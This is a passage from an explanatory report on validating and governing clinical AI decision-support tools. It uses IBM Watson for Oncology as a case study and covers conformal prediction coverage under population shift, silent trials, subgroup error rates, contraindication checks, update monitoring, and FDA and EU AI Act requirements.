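The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the method can meet it and still do badly for one group. If 900 patients with common cancers have 94% coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct answer) and 100 with rare cancers have 54%, the average is 90%. A specialist centre where half of the patients have rare cancers would get only 74%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) changed the mix of diagnoses in its test set, and the guarantee failed even though the images came from the same source.

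Average coverage is also a poor guide to how often the sets a clinician would act on are wrong. Suppose coverage is 90% across 1,000 patients, and 600 of them get a single option. All 100 misses could be among those 600, which would make the single options wrong 17% of the time. A hospital therefore has to measure the error rate of single-option sets separately.

Results can be very good when the patients are similar to the calibration cases. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a 2025 study of multiple sclerosis, used 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients for calibration. The error rate on the test data was very close to whatever rate the researchers had set.

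Coverage can also fall far below its target in a new population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on two populations, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 97% on data from the original source but fell to 22–25% on MIMIC, a database of American hospital records. One model used logistic regression, the method behind Watson's quiz confidence, and gave exactly one answer for each patient in the new population. About three-quarters of those answers were wrong, and a clinician who took a single answer as a sign of certainty would have trusted them all.

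The researchers regard the drop in coverage as useful because it warns the operator that the model no longer suits its patients. But the operator would have noticed the drop only by finding out the correct answers, since the model's own answers still looked confident. With a target of 90%, about 18 of 20 checked patients should have the right answer in their set. Here it would have been about five, so even a very small local check would have revealed the problem.

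One attempt to repair the method for language models, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This weighting consistently improved coverage on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, but it can't help much if none of the calibration cases resembles the new patient. Collecting fresh local calibration cases is more dependable, though *Pitfalls* warns that doing so for every use could be a very large burden.

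### Choosing labels and testing silently

The hospital has to write down what will count as a right answer before any local test. For cancer treatment, this could be an option that a panel with outside members considers acceptable under the current local guideline. *AI as an intervention* recommends also measuring an outcome closely related to what matters for patients, such as severe side effects within a month. Asking IBM for its definition in writing should have exposed Watson's most basic fault, which was that green options were the ones preferred by one or two doctors per cancer. It would not have exposed the advice to give bevacizumab to a bleeding patient, which probably went against the trainers' preferences.

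The next step is a silent trial, in which the assistant runs in the hospital's own systems on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists choosing risk thresholds as one purpose of such trials. Success at another hospital can't replace the trial, because a tool "that works in one hospital may not work in another", as a researcher says in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

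Silent evaluation has no standard method yet. A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found no formal guidance and large differences in how researchers describe it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* offers a good checklist, though it is meant for AI used in heart-rhythm drug therapy. The developers first lock the model so that it can't change during the test. The hospital then checks its calibration, how it performs in different groups, how often data are missing, how long it takes to respond and how often it receives data from patients it doesn't support. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests with deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

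A silent trial can't show how patients would have done on the assistant's advice when their doctors chose something else, so the hospital still needs a blinded panel to judge those cases.

A silent trial of Watson would have shown a hospital how many of its patients the system could not handle, and how often the advice departed from local practice, as in the Dutch test. In Houston, it could have revealed that the Oncology Expert Advisor misread treatment histories. But a silent trial might easily have missed rare cases of dangerous advice, and it can't detect over-reliance because clinicians never see the advice.

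### Subgroups and independent safeguards

An overall error rate of 1% can hide a much higher rate in one group. If 1,000 patients include 50 with kidney disease, and all ten errors are among those 50, their error rate is 20%. The hospital should decide how to group patients before it sees the results, including by cancer type, stage, age, other serious illnesses and the language of the notes. By the rule of three, each group needs its own 300 cases without an error to support a claim that its error rate is at most 1%. Few hospitals could collect that many for every group. Until they can, the cautious policy is to refer every patient in the groups with too few cases.

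This check would have detected differences like the one between lung and breast cancer in Bangkok. It probably would not have found the bevacizumab error, because newly diagnosed lung cancer patients with severe bleeding are too rare to form a group of their own.

A simple contraindication rule could have caught that error. Such rules check each recommended drug against the patient's conditions, allergies and other medicines, and block the drug or raise an alarm if there is a conflict. They don't use the confidence score, so they work equally well on confident errors. If they caught 30 of the 40 remaining errors in the referral example, the error rate among accepted answers would drop from 5% to 1.25%.

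The rules have to be independent of the assistant in practice as well. If the assistant overlooks a note about bleeding and passes its own summary of the record to the rules, they will miss the bleeding too. The rules should use data that a person has entered or checked, and the list of contraindications should come from the drug's official labelling. Rules also produce false alarms, and the clinicians at Penda Health often failed to act fully even on good warnings, so the rules should interrupt clinicians only for combinations that could cause serious injury.

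Contraindication rules would not have stopped Watson from recommending chemotherapy that was unnecessary under the Dutch guideline, because unnecessary treatment isn't always contraindicated. They also can't detect a missing scan or blood test, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study. A separate checklist of the steps that the guideline requires for each diagnosis would catch some errors of both kinds.

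### Monitoring updates and deciding when to stop

A vendor's update can change the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. Any of these can affect how often answers above the threshold are right, so the hospital can't use its 300 clean cases as evidence about the new version. It should repeat the tests on its test patients before the update goes live, then check a new sample of real ones. The sample has to include high-confidence answers, because checking only referred cases would never reveal a confident error.

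Reruns would have shown customers when IBM changed Watson's advice on irinotecan. But they could have missed Watson's slow response to new research, a fault Andrew Norden described in his slides. If the guideline changes but the hospital doesn't revise its answer key, an outdated assistant still scores perfectly.

Checking real cases is difficult. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* points out that the correct answer may arrive late or never. A good system can also appear to get worse because it changes what happens to patients. For example, if an assistant correctly warns of kidney damage and the doctor prevents the damage by lowering the dose, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Reviewers therefore need to judge whether the warning was reasonable at the time.

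Hospitals should set their stopping limits before the assistant goes live and people come to depend on it. The limits could be a single confirmed recommendation that might have killed a patient, or seven errors in a sample of 300 accepted answers. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of reaching seven errors is about 3%, so false alarms would be uncommon. If the rate has risen to 3%, the chance is about 80%. Someone needs the authority to switch the assistant off, and the clinic must be able to work without it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but few direct studies of organisations applying them.

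IBM kept selling Watson after Norden's warnings. A contractual limit on bad advice, with a duty to report it, would have forced IBM and its customers to decide whether to continue. But it would not have helped with bad advice that nobody involved recognized as bad.

### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its current policy in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. This guidance replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It is a nonbinding interpretation of a binding law.

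Under that law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of measurements, and it must work with ordinary medical information. It must support the decisions of health professionals, so software that advises patients directly is a device. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

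For the last criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because clinicians would not have time for a review and automation bias increases under time pressure.

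One of the FDA's examples, software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using the results of clinical studies, is close to what IBM sold. Such software can avoid being classed as a medical device if it shows the full study reports, how it chose them, how strong each one is, which ones best match the patient and why it ranked the drugs as it did. It also has to show the warnings and contraindications from the current labelling. Watson for Oncology would probably not have qualified, because its ratings came from its trainers' choices and a separate search supplied the articles. Had it met the labelling requirement, it would have shown the doctor the bleeding warning for bevacizumab.

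In oncology, a small difference in input can determine whether software counts as a device. Software that suggests lung cancer drugs from a mutation result typed in by a doctor can fall outside the definition, provided the result comes from an authorised test, but software that reads the raw file of genetic variants is a device.

The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, calibration or confidence threshold for software that meets the four criteria. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. Such an assistant can therefore reach a hospital without the FDA examining its confidence score. *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reports that on 7 January the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical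 evaluation of medical software. The firm calls the January changes a significant shift, while Cooley, another law firm, describes the decision support revision as incremental.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. An AI medical device is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including decision support software, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

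According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that state its accuracy, the metrics used and the circumstances that could reduce accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups and the data used in training and testing. Watson's customers could have learned from these disclosures about the invented patients and the small number of trainers. But a provider could still measure accuracy against its own experts' preferences, so a hospital would need to ask what counted as correct.

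According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The trial in Pakistan supports that concern because flawed advice misled doctors who had already taken a course on evaluating AI output. Neither article sets a confidence threshold or requires a calibrated score.

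These duties do not yet apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

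Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the language model behind an assistant would probably count as a significant change. European device law applies in the meantime, but a revision of it is pending. The European Commission has proposed making device law the main set of rules for medical AI and limiting how far the AI Act applies, so the duties could change again before 2028. A hospital that buys an assistant now can ask for the same disclosures in its contract.
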